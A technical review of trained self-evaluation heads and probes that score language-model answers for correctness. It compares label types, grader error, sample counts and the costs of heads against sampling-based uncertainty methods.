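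The score from a head that reads the question's last token, like P(IK), can be used to route a hard question to a stronger model before the weaker one starts answering. But the head gives every answer to a question the same score. If the model sometimes answers KRAS G12C and sometimes G12D, the hidden state at the end of the question is identical both times, so only a head that reads after the answer can score the two answers differently.

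There is good evidence that a model's hidden states carry a usable signal before it answers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that linear probes on these early states predicted success on mathematics and coding tasks much better than question length or word frequencies did. Comparing probes with such simple features is important because a probe could look impressive merely by measuring length. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable*, prompt length alone predicted above chance whether the model's code would pass its tests. To correct for this, the paper subtracts from each number in the hidden state the part that a straight-line relation to prompt length explains, then trains the probe on what remains.

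Probes can also score a reasoning model's answers before it finishes reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) describes probes that read the hidden states during the chain of reasoning and can stop the model once it reaches an answer that scores well. This saves tokens because reasoning models often keep checking after they have found the correct answer.

### Attention maps and single claims

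A long answer can mix true and false claims, and a single score for the whole text doesn't show which claims are false. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, built heads that score each claim separately. These heads use the model's attention as their main input and do not use hidden states.

Attention is the step in each layer where a token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens. The model computes a weight for each earlier token, and an attention map is the table of these weights for a whole text. Each layer has several attention units, usually called attention heads, working in parallel. They are part of the language model and are unrelated to self-evaluation heads.

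For each token, Shelmanov and colleagues collect the attention weights to the few tokens just before it, from every unit in every layer. Looking back two tokens worked best, which gives 2,048 numbers per token for Mistral 7B, with its 32 layers of 32 units each. The head also receives the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. A small network compresses these features and marks the tokens that belong to the claim being judged. A small transformer, the same kind of network as the language model, then processes the whole text. The head averages the results over the claim's tokens and outputs the probability that the claim is false. It has about 10 million parameters and takes up 40 megabytes of memory.

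For training data, Mistral wrote 3,300 biographies, and GPT-4o split them into 57,671 claims and marked each as supported, unsupported or too general to judge. The marking cost about $100. *Gaokerena* (2026), which adapts these heads to a Persian medical model, describes how to label tokens for training. Every token in a false claim gets a 1, every token in a supported claim gets a 0, and all other tokens get a code that makes the loss ignore them.

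Shelmanov and colleagues measured the heads by PR-AUC, the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged claims that are really unsupported) against recall (the share of unsupported claims that get flagged). Unlike AUROC's, its chance level depends on how common unsupported claims are. On new biographies, random scoring reached 0.29, the best method without training reached 0.50, and the attention-based head reached 0.66. The next best trained head, which uses hidden states and several other features, reached 0.61. On seven other topics, including cities and films, the attention-based head scored highest on all but landmarks, where another method beat it by 0.35 to 0.34. None of the competing methods sampled several answers, so the experiment doesn't compare heads with sampling.

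With the same architecture, Shelmanov and colleagues got a higher PR-AUC from attention and token probabilities (0.642) than from hidden states (0.582). Adding hidden states to attention and token probabilities lowered the PR-AUC to 0.589. Heads that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while those that used attention could train for ten passes without overfitting.

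*Truth from uncertainty* (2025), an article from Shelmanov's university, MBZUAI, quotes his explanation that a detector that uses hidden states tends to memorize which topics the model handles well. The input comparison doesn't test this explanation, because training and validation both used biographies.

The same article overstates the heads' advantage in other languages. A head trained on English biographies from Gemma 2 9B scored 0.44 in German, 0.54 in Chinese and 0.58 in Russian. MBZUAI presents this as a lead of 13, 10 and 9 points over other systems, but that lead is only over systems without training. Lookback Lens, a trained logistic regression that also uses attention, scored 0.39, 0.48 and 0.58, which ties with the head in Russian.

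### Frozen or fine-tuned

Shelmanov and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the head, so the model's answers stay the same. Scoring adds 4.9% to the time needed to generate the text, not counting the time spent extracting claims.

Training the model along with the head can give a better score. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) compares a probe on frozen states with a version that also trains low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's weights. Good performance depended on letting the hidden states change and on phrasing the task as a question in the prompt. Training on about 1,000 marked answers was enough to beat the untrained scores by a wide margin.

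The drawback of using adapters is that the adapted model is no longer the one that wrote the answer. To keep the original answers, you have to generate them with the adapters off, then run the text through the model again with the adapters on to score it. A probe on a frozen model doesn't need this second pass, because it uses hidden states that the model has already computed.

### Gnosis: reading the whole trace

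*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, December 2025) presented Gnosis, a head for frozen models. Its inputs are the hidden states and attention maps from the entire question and answer. Two streams each produce a short summary vector, and a small network turns the pair into a probability that the answer is correct. Gnosis has about 5 million parameters.

Texts vary in length, so Gnosis first reduces its inputs to a fixed size. In the hidden-state stream, it takes the last layer's state for every token and pools the sequence into 192 positions. For a text of 12,000 tokens, each position covers about 62 tokens. Convolutions combine neighbouring positions over several distances to detect local patterns. Attention layers then relate all 192 positions to one another and condense them into the summary. Ghasemabadi and Niu use only the last layer to save memory, although the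 plateau in the layer comparison above came at somewhat earlier layers.

The attention stream uses maps from every fifth layer. At 12,000 tokens, a single map has 144 million entries, so Gnosis pools each one into a grid of 256 by 256. A small image-processing network extracts patterns from the grid, and fixed formulas measure properties such as how spread out the attention is and how much of it falls on nearby tokens. Further layers combine the results from all the maps, using learned markers for the layer and attention unit that each came from.

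The grid can't be much coarser. At 64 by 64, the attention stream's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Taking maps only from the first and last layers lowered it to 0.64.

Training used about 14,000 competition mathematics problems, with two generated answers each, and 40,000 TriviaQA questions, with one each. Software marked the answers by comparing them with the reference answers, and discarded outputs that contained no valid answer. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest model tested, generating the answers and training the head took about 12 hours on two A100 graphics processors and cost about $25 in cloud computing.

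Ghasemabadi and Niu used Qwen3 1.7B to compare Gnosis with a trained probe that reads only the last token of the answer. They also tested each stream by itself. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Test questions | Last-token probe | Attention maps only | Hidden states only | Gnosis (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
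| MMLU-Pro | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

MMLU-Pro is a set of academic questions from 14 fields, including law and psychology. Gnosis also roughly halved the probe's calibration error on all three sets, for example from 0.19 to 0.09 in mathematics.

These results agree only partly with those of Shelmanov and colleagues. On trivia, hidden states were much better than attention maps, and adding the maps did not help. On MMLU-Pro, the only kind of question absent from the training data, attention maps led by 0.02. Shelmanov's explanation would predict a lead there, but one this small is weak evidence. Someone scoring short factual answers could leave out the attention stream and avoid having to extract the maps.

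Reading more tokens isn't enough by itself. When Ghasemabadi and Niu averaged all the last-layer states and fed the result to a small network, the AUROC was 0.82, apparently on the mathematics problems, below the last-token probe's 0.86. The gain came from the layers that model how the states change along the text. The probe was also weaker than it could have been, because it read the last token rather than the exact answer or the end of the first sentence.

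### Larger siblings and unfinished answers

A head trained with Qwen3 1.7B could also judge answers from larger models in the same family. On answers from the 4-billion-parameter thinking model, it reached an AUROC of 0.93 in mathematics, 0.86 on TriviaQA and 0.81 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.96, 0.89 and 0.82 for a head trained for that model. On answers from the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.83 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.86 and 0.83 for that model's own head. The transfer worked best between models with similar answer styles, and less well from a thinking model to one that answers directly.

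Ghasemabadi and Niu don't explain how the borrowed head gets its input. The larger models have longer hidden-state vectors, which a head built for the small model couldn't take directly. Presumably the small model processes the larger model's answer and Gnosis takes the small model's internals as input, which would make Gnosis a cross-model probe. In that case, judging an answer requires an extra pass through the small model.

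Gnosis can also score an unfinished answer, because pooling converts text of any length to a fixed size. Although Ghasemabadi and Niu trained it only on complete answers, Gnosis was as accurate after 40% of a mathematics answer as the last-token probe and an 8-billion-parameter reward model (a separate network trained to grade answers) were after the whole answer. A system could use this to abandon a failing attempt early, but nobody knows when a model has reached 40% of an answer it is still writing. A working version would have to check after fixed numbers of tokens, which could give different results.

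### Checking the claims for Gnosis

In Ghasemabadi and Niu's own results, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes outperformed Gnosis at grading the same answers, although they write that Gnosis consistently outperforms large external judges. On mathematics answers from gpt-oss-20b, Gemini had an AUROC of 0.92 and Gnosis 0.85. Gemini also did better on that model's MMLU-Pro answers (0.78 to 0.75) and on TriviaQA answers from Qwen3 1.7B (0.90 to 0.87). Gnosis did better in most of the other comparisons, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, and a newer judge might do better.

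The advantage in speed is much clearer. Gnosis takes about 25 milliseconds per judgement with answer limits of both 12,000 and 24,000 tokens, while the 8-billion-parameter reward model takes 930 milliseconds at the lower limit and 2,465 at the higher. The constant time suggests that the 25 milliseconds cover only the work after pooling, since doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of entries to pool in each attention map. Fast attention software also avoids storing complete maps, so a user may have to switch to a slower implementation to get them.

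The main comparison also lacks a sampling baseline, which is a bigger gap. Ghasemabadi and Niu argue that sampling takes too much compute, but they don't measure agreement among several answers on the same problems. Their results therefore support Gnosis over a last-token probe and various scores computed from a single answer, but don't show whether eight or ten samples would rank the answers better.

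Most of the test questions were also similar to the training questions. Both sets drew on TriviaQA, although they shared no questions, and the mathematics problems came from competitions similar to those used in training. MMLU-Pro was the main test on unfamiliar questions. Gnosis scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on it across the models, well below the 0.93 to 0.96 it scored in mathematics for the Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters.

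Finally, Ghasemabadi and Niu left out all cases where the model gave no valid final answer. This removed 7% of the mathematics cases for Qwen3 1.7B and 36% for Qwen3 8B. Leaving these cases out is reasonable, because software can detect a missing answer without a self-evaluation head. But the 8B model's mathematics score therefore covers only 64% of the cases, and probably the easier ones, since a model is more likely to run out of tokens on a hard problem.

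## Choosing the training labels and how many to collect

A head learns to predict the labels in its training data, so the choice of label determines what its score means. For the Sotorasib question, suppose the model correctly answers KRAS G12C at a temperature near 0, but when ten answers are sampled at a higher temperature, seven name G12C and three name G12D. The accuracy label for the low-temperature answer is 1. The expected-accuracy label, which is the share of sampled answers that are right, is 0.7. The semantic entropy of a seven-to-three split is 0.611, so the entropy label is "high" or "low" depending on the threshold.

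If every answer had been G12D, the accuracy and expected-accuracy labels would both be 0. The entropy label would be "low", the same as for a question the model always gets right, so a head trained on entropy labels would not learn to tell the two cases apart.

### Right or wrong on one answer

An accuracy label requires one generated answer, one reference answer and one comparison between them. If the head reads the hidden state after the answer, its score estimates the probability that this answer is right.

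Each training label should be the grade of the answer that users will see. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes two common ways to give each question a single label. One is to grade the greedy answer, which the model produces by always choosing the most likely token, and the other is to grade 20 sampled answers and use the majority label. Suppose nine of the 20 samples give the same right answer and the other eleven give eleven different wrong answers. The majority label is "wrong", although the right answer is by far the most common and is probably also the greedy answer. Training on that label would teach the head to give a good answer a low score.

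For code, automated tests can supply the labels. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* labeled each task by whether the model's first attempt passed. A probe on the last prompt token reached an average AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits of the tasks, while prompt length alone reached 0.657.

### Errors by automatic graders

Grading free-text answers usually requires another language model. The grader receives the question, the reference and the answer, and outputs whether the answer matches the reference. The head then learns the grader's mistakes as if they were correct labels.

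The grader's error rate depends heavily on the set-up. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports a hand check of 100 outputs from three models that found only one grading error, caused by a long paraphrase. In that experiment, the model had to put a single final answer in a box, and the grader could reply only yes or no. More generally, however, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that graders' decisions shift with the wording of the prompt, the position of the material and the grader's own knowledge. Many pipelines still treat the gradings as truth.

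Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the probability that the grader accepts it is

$$q = 0.95\,p + 0.15\,(1-p)$$

and the head learns to output *q*. An answer with *p* = 0.9 gets 0.87, and one with *p* = 0.1 gets 0.23. The order of the scores stays the same, and anyone who knows the two error rates can recover *p* as (*q* − 0.15)/0.80. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct a model's measured accuracy for both kinds of grader error, using a set of answers that people have graded. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) also estimates the two rates on a small hand-graded set.

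This correction works only if the grader errs equally often on every kind of answer. If it tends to reject long correct answers, the head learns to give long answers lower scores. That changes the ranking, and more labels from the same grader don't help. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* therefore uses one model to grade the training set and a different one to grade the test set. A head that has learned the first grader's biases then benefits less from them in testing, unless both graders share those biases.

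*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured how hallucination detectors perform when 15% of their training labels are wrong. The wrong labels came from a language model, from human annotators who disagreed with the rest, or from random flipping. Detectors trained with these errors did worse on a clean test set. They were fine-tuned language models that judged answers based on retrieved documents, so the size of the effect may differ for a small head on a frozen model.

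Wrong labels in the test set distort the comparison between scores. Suppose half the answers are right, and the grader mislabels a random 10% of the right answers and a random 10% of the wrong ones. A score with a true AUROC of 0.90 will then appear to have 0.82, and a score with 0.60 will appear to have 0.58. The better score drops more, so the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.24. Ilia (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, found a similar pattern in question answering with four models, seven uncertainty scores and both human and automatic gradings. Grading errors distorted the results most for the most informative scores. A grader's overall performance only roughly indicated how much its errors distorted the results.

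Grading a couple of hundred answers by hand is therefore worthwhile. If the true error rate is about 5%, a random sample of 200 estimates it with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses a linear probe on the grader's hidden states to estimate how likely each judgement is to be wrong, and these estimates can help in choosing further answers to check.

### The share of sampled answers that are right

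An expected-accuracy label requires sampling and grading several answers to each question. The head's score then estimates how often the model answers the question correctly, as P(IK) did. This label suits a head that reads only the question, but it would be a mistake for a head that also reads the answer, because the wrong answer G12D would get the same 0.7 label as the right one.

Averaging over samples reduces randomness in the label but not the grader's systematic errors. If the grader rejects a correct synonym, it will probably reject it every time.

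Yang and colleagues trained linear probes on this target for Olmo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The probes read the hidden state at the last token of the question, averaged over all layers. In the main experiments, each training label came from 100 answers. For a true success rate μ and *k* answers, the variance of such a label is

$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{k}$$

At a success rate of 0.5, this gives a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 answers and 31 points with ten, so a ten-sample label is a poor estimate for any single question. But when Yang and colleagues retrained the probes with ten-sample labels, the results hardly changed. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) against success rates measured from 100 answers.

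| Questions and model | 100 samples per training question | 10 samples per training question |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: Olmo-3-7B | 0.110 | 0.112 |
| TriviaQA: Qwen3-8B | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| TriviaQA: gpt-oss-20b | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| GSM8K: Olmo-3-7B | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| GSM8K: Qwen3-8B | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| GSM8K: gpt-oss-20b | 0.029 | 0.029 |

Both training sets had 7,473 questions, so sampling 10 answers per question instead of 100 cut the number of answers to generate and grade from 747,300 to 74,730 per set. There's no good reason for noisier labels to give a better probe, so the gains on TriviaQA are probably due to chance.

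Ten-sample labels work because their errors average out over thousands of questions. The probe's own errors are also much larger than the noise that more samples would remove. On TriviaQA, the Olmo probe's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.110 against the measured success rates. Sampling noise adds at most 0.025 to the variance of a ten-sample label and at most 0.0025 to that of a 100-sample label. By the same argument, someone with plenty of questions and references should use more questions and grade fewer answers to each. Even one randomly sampled answer per question trains a question-only head towards the same success rate, though with much noisier labels.

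Expected accuracy helps predict whether repeated attempts will succeed. If a question has a success rate *p*, at least one of *k* independent attempts will be right with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For *p* = 0.3 and four attempts, that is 0.76. Yang and colleagues tested such predictions for 64 attempts by Qwen3-8B at 500 competition mathematics problems. The probe's mean squared error was 0.013, compared with 0.154 for a forecast based on knowing whether one sampled answer was right, because one success or failure is weak evidence about 64 attempts.

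The probe had a lower Brier score than ten-sample self-consistency in 13 of 21 cases across all three models and seven question sets. Part of this advantage comes from having labels, since the probe had learned each set's typical success rate and self-consistency was not recalibrated. Self-consistency did better on GSM8K for all three models. For gpt-oss-20b, remapping the model's stated confidence with the same training labels matched or beat the probe on all seven sets, so this is worth trying before building a head for anyone with labels.

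The labels strictly apply only to the temperature at which the model generated the answers, but a moderate change in temperature affects them little. When Yang and colleagues lowered the temperature to a half or a quarter of the recommended setting, the success rates of individual TriviaQA questions had a rank correlation of at least 0.92 with those at the recommended setting. On GSM8K the correlation fell as low as 0.64, but most success rates there are close to 1 and the absolute changes were small.

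### High or low semantic entropy

Entropy labels need several samples per question but no reference answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, used them to train logistic probes. For each training question, the model first writes a greedy answer, and software saves a hidden state from the last token of either the question or the answer. The model then writes ten more answers at a temperature of 1, and software groups them by meaning and computes the entropy from the group sizes. (The paper prints the wrong divisor for the group shares, the number of groups instead of the number of answers.)

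Logistic regression needs two classes, so Kossen and colleagues split the entropies at a threshold γ. They choose the γ that leaves the values on each side as close as possible to their own average:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{\gamma}\left[\sum_{H_j<\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}})^2+\sum_{H_j\ge\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}})^2\right]$$

Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.325, 1.228, 1.609 and 2.303. Splitting between 0.325 and 1.228 gives a total squared distance from the group means of 0.66. Moving the split one question higher gives 1.25, and moving it one lower gives 2.04. The first split gives the smallest total, so the first three questions get the label "low" and the last three "high".

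The exact rule for setting the labels matters little. Splitting the questions into two equal halves did only slightly worse, and graded labels did no better than two classes in early tests. For long answers, Kossen and colleagues also dropped the training questions between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy, which helped slightly with Llama-2 70B but which they found unnecessary with Llama-3 70B.

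The resulting score is the probability that the model's entropy on this question exceeds the threshold, which depends on the training questions. The score's complement can rank answers by confidence, but it isn't a probability of being right. Converting the score into one requires some answers marked right or wrong, but training can use any questions, including user questions that nobody has answered.

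### How entropy labels compare with accuracy labels

Kossen and colleagues tested five models on four question sets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages, here without the passages) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). They used 2,000 training questions for short answers and 1,000 for full-sentence answers. They trained accuracy probes on the same number of questions, using the same kind of logistic regression. They graded short answers by word overlap with the reference answer and used GPT-4 or GPT-4o to grade the long ones.

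The probes predicted their own labels well, with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95 at the end of a short answer and slightly lower ones at the end of the question. On BioASQ, however, a probe can do well by recognizing yes-or-no questions, which are common there and tend to have low entropy because their answers have few possible meanings. Kossen and colleagues suggest this as the reason for Llama-2 7B's very high AUROCs on that dataset.

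When a passage containing the answer was added to each TriviaQA question, the average entropy of Llama-2 7B fell from 1.84 to 0.50 and its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%. The probe's predictions of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, although its training data contained no such passages. A probe that recognized only the topic of the question would probably not have lowered its predictions.

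On familiar questions, the choice of label made little difference to judging whether answers were right. Across the models and answer lengths, the average gap in AUROC ranged from 2.8 points in favour of entropy labels to 2.0 points in favour of accuracy labels. On new question sets, entropy labels did better every time.

| Model | Lead of entropy labels on new question sets, in AUROC points (± standard error) |
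|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-2 70B, two answer lengths | 7.9 ± 3.0 and 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the test behind these results. In the main text and the evaluation appendix, each probe is trained on one question set and tested on the other three, but in the captions of the layer-by-layer plots for Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, it is trained on three sets and tested on the fourth. The appendix states that its description applies to the tables and bar charts, so entropy labels' leads of 2.2 to 10.5 points are for probes trained on a single set. Training on a single set makes the test hard for accuracy labels, because a probe that sees only one kind of question is more likely to learn patterns specific to it. If the captions are correct, entropy labels also led when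 probes were trained on three sets, but the paper gives no averages for that case.

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for the lead. The first is that entropy is a property of the model itself, so hidden states may reflect it more directly than they reflect agreement with an outside reference. In their experiments, probes did predict entropy labels more accurately than accuracy labels. The second is that accuracy probes learn which topics in the training set the model handles badly, which is of little use on other question sets. Grading errors could also contribute. When answers are graded by word overlap, a probe that learns the grading errors in one question set scores better on that set but loses the advantage on another. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

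Semantic entropy and P(True) with ten fresh samples still did better than the entropy-trained probes on new question sets. Training on entropy labels moves the sampling to the training stage but loses some accuracy.

### Later evidence on the choice of label

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, compared an entropy target with right-or-wrong labels, but they trained Qwen2.5-7B to write down its uncertainty and did not use a head. Their entropy measures how widely the embeddings of sampled answers spread. They fitted a curve to convert this entropy into a probability of error, then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for stating a value close to that probability. With right-or-wrong labels, the reward was based on the squared difference between the stated value and the correctness of the answer. Both versions trained on TriviaQA and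 Natural Questions, but not on GSM8K.

| Training target | Familiar questions: ECE | Familiar questions: AUROC | GSM8K: ECE | GSM8K: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy, mapped to a probability | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The entropy target gave much better calibration, but its lead in ranking on new questions disappeared. This is a reason not to count on the 10-point lead that Kossen and colleagues found with Mistral 7B, although the result comes from one model and one new task, and the two rewards differ in shape as well as in target. Fitting the curve required marked answers, so this method loses the main practical advantage of entropy labels.

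The finding that sampling ranks answers better than a trained head also has a counterexample. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues found that agreement among ten samples ranked answers poorly on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, while models fine-tuned on accuracy labels did much better. They grouped the samples by meaning and scored each answer by the probability of the group closest to it, which differs somewhat from semantic entropy.

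### How many questions to label

Kapoor and colleagues also provide the most useful learning curve. They graded one greedy answer per question and trained Llama-2 and Mistral models, with adapters, on between 200 and about 20,000 of these examples. They tested the models on a version of MMLU without answer options. About 1,000 examples were enough to beat both the untrained scores and the sampling baseline. Calibration and ranking kept improving with more examples, but the gains shrank after about 5,000.

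This curve describes fine-tuned models, so it may not apply to a probe on frozen hidden states. In the same experiments, a frozen probe trained on the full set beat the untrained scores on multiple-choice questions but was much weaker than fine-tuning when the model had to write its own answer. More labels may not close that gap. However, fine-tuning needs a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions. The average ECE was 0.299 without the penalty and 0.108 with it.

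Results from 2026 suggest that a few hundred labels can be enough to train a probe for one narrow kind of task, but aren't always. The probe for code correctness used only 444 tasks in total. Yang and colleagues had 348 training questions for GPQA, and the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the true success rates was 0.40 for Olmo-3-7B, 0.21 for gpt-oss-20b and −0.01 for Qwen3-8B. With 918 training problems from the AIME competition, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.59 for all three models. The questions were also different, so the improvement can't be attributed to the number of labels alone.

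The balance of right and wrong answers in the labels also matters. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the three models were right only 2% to 4% of the time, and the probes' rank correlations were between 0.03 and 0.16. At a success rate of 3%, a thousand accuracy labels contain about 30 right answers, too few for the probe to learn much from. A builder with labels like these should add easier questions before collecting more of the same. To judge whether more labels would help, one can train the head on 250, 500 and 1,000 of the existing ones and see whether the AUROC on held-out questions is still rising.

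### A labelling budget for 2,000 questions

The table counts the answers that the model must generate and the answers that must be checked against a reference. The entropy row includes one greedy answer per question, which supplies the hidden state. A head that reads only the question doesn't need the greedy answer, so the total falls to 20,000.

| Label | Answers generated | Answers graded |
|---|---|---|
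| Accuracy, one answer | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected accuracy, 10 samples | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected accuracy, 100 samples | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Entropy, 10 samples | 22,000 | 0 |

Entropy labels also require entailment checks. Ten answers to a question take 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, so 2,000 questions take 18,000 to 90,000 comparisons, each with up to two runs of a small classifier. The Bayesian estimator by Ciosek and colleagues needed 41% fewer samples on average, which could reduce the 20,000 samples to about 11,800. However, they measured that saving when using entropy to detect wrong answers, so it needs to be tested for training labels.

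Every plan also needs marked answers for testing. Using another 500 questions with one answer each adds 500 to both columns, so the zero for entropy labels becomes 500.

Grouping the answers by meaning and grading one from each group reduces the 20,000 gradings for expected accuracy to between 4,000 and 8,000, assuming two to four groups per question. A single mistake then affects every answer in its group, however. The same 20,000 samples also provide entropy labels, so a builder who has references for only some of the questions can use entropy labels for all of them and compare the two kinds of head on the questions that have both kinds of label.

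## What each method costs

Most of the work for a self-evaluation head goes into training it, while sampling takes roughly the same amount of compute for every question. The choice therefore depends on how many questions a system will answer before its model changes and the head needs retraining.

| Method | Before the first question | For each question | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
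| Sampling, ten extra answers | A threshold | Ten answers and up to 90 entailment checks | A new threshold |
| Head with accuracy labels | Training answers, grading, training, a threshold | A small network on the model's activations | All the preparation again |
| Head with entropy labels | Ten samples per training question, training, a threshold | A small network on the model's activations | All the preparation again |

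Setting a threshold takes some marked answers with any of these methods, so that cost hardly affects the comparison.

### Extra answers and entailment checks

The number of extra answers a system generates depends on which answer it shows users. If it shows a low-temperature answer and draws ten samples only to check it, it generates ten extra answers. If it shows the majority answer from ten samples, it generates nine.

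Grouping ten answers by meaning takes at most 90 entailment checks, which cost little with a small classifier but more with a large language model. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) lists May 2026 prices for GPT-5-mini of $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. At those prices, 90 checks cost $0.0043, assuming each uses 150 input tokens and 5 output tokens. If the ten answers cost $0.01 to generate, the checks add 43%.

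*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) states that the cost of sampling rises in proportion to the number of samples, typically 5 to 20. This is true of the generated tokens but not always of the prompt, because software can process a prompt once and reuse the result for every sample. Suppose a prompt contains a 2,000-token document and each answer has 50 tokens. At the May 2026 prices for Gemini 3.1 Pro ($2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens), ten answers cost $0.046 if requested separately, or $0.010 if the provider charges for the shared prompt only once.

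Each additional sample also helps less. For Olmo-3-7B on TriviaQA, Yang and colleagues measured a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.123 for self-consistency with five samples, 0.112 with ten and 0.105 with twenty. Their probe scored 0.110, so sampling needed more than ten answers per question to beat it. With gpt-oss-20b, more samples made the score worse, from 0.127 with five to 0.141 with twenty. More samples don't help when a model usually gives the same wrong answer.

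### Delay and memory

Drawing samples one after another makes the user wait a long time. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B took an average of 12.79 seconds to generate a response on one GH200 graphics processor, so ten responses in sequence would take about 128 seconds.

Sampling in parallel is much faster than sampling one answer at a time, but the score can't be computed until the slowest answer is finished. If one answer in ten takes twice as long as usual, ten samples have a 65% chance of including at least one slow answer. In the timings by Yu and colleagues, eight full chains of reasoning took 2.39 times as long as one, which means much of the work ran in parallel.

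Generating samples in parallel also takes memory, because the software keeps intermediate results for every token of every unfinished answer. For Llama-3.1-8B at 16-bit precision, these results take up about 0.13 MB per token. Ten answers of 1,000 tokens need 1.3 GB, and ten reasoning chains of 10,000 tokens need 13 GB. On a busy server, this leaves less room for other users' requests.

A head adds very little to generation time or memory use. In tests by Shelmanov and colleagues, the size of the head hardly affected speed. Their own head added 4.9% to the generation time. SAPLMA, a smaller network that uses hidden states, added 4.7%, although it took up only 4 MB, a tenth as much memory.

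Some heads need a second pass over the finished text, for example to score it with adapters switched on. This also takes little time compared with generating an answer. In the GH200 timings, 20 passes took 0.90 seconds, or 0.045 seconds each, less than half a percent of the time taken to generate the response.

Few studies directly time heads and sampling on the same hardware. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, ran both on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and took up about 5 GB when compressed to 4 bits per weight. The experiment covered three models and four datasets and took four to eight hours. Most of that time went to sampling, which drew 15 completions per prompt, while the probes needed one pass per answer. Aiersilan gives no times per question. The experiment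 also doesn't compare accuracy fairly, because the probes were applied to answers supplied by the datasets, while the sampling scores didn't use those answers.

In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) score an answer by how much small changes to the model's weights would change the answer's probability. The score needs no training and no extra completions. On one H100 processor, computing it was 46 to 107 times faster than computing scores that draw extra completions, not counting the time to generate the original answer, which all the scores need. But it ranked answers poorly. Its AUROC was 0.63 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and near chance on TriviaQA.

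### Preparing a head

The $25 for Gnosis is about $1.04 per GPU-hour. Shelmanov and colleagues used about 150 GPU-hours per head, including the search for good training settings, which would cost about $156 at the same rate. A builder should expect to pay for several training runs, not just the final one.

Grading can cost much more than computing. Machine grading cost Shelmanov and colleagues about 3 cents per biography, and *SeSE* (2025) reports a similarly low cost of $1 to $5 per experimental run for grading short answers with GPT-5-mini. But if a person grades the answers at an assumed $1 each, 1,000 labels cost $1,000. Staff time may cost as much again, since building and testing a head can easily take several days.

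Storing the activations takes little space if the head uses only one token per answer. For Olmo-3-7B, Yang and colleagues used 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers for each question, one from each layer and one from before the first layer. At two bytes per number, that is 270 KB per question and 2 GB for the 7,473 training questions. Averaging each question's 33 vectors before saving them reduces the total to 61 MB. But saving every layer for every token of a 1,000-token answer takes 270 MB, and 7,473 such answers would take 2 TB. Someone who wants to try several layers and tokens can save space by choosing the candidate positions before generating the training answers. Yang and colleagues extracted the activations and trained their probes on a single 20 GB graphics processor.

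The software that runs the model must also supply the model's activations each time a user asks a question. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, the semantic entropy probe returns an invalid score if an answer's activations are missing. A live system needs a rule for these cases, such as sending the answer to a person.

### The break-even number of questions

Let *F* be the one-off cost of the head, *m* the number of extra samples per question and *c* the cost of one answer. Sampling for *Q* questions costs *Q* × *m* × *c*. Ignoring the small cost of running the head, the two methods cost the same when

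$$Q = \frac{F}{m \times c}$$

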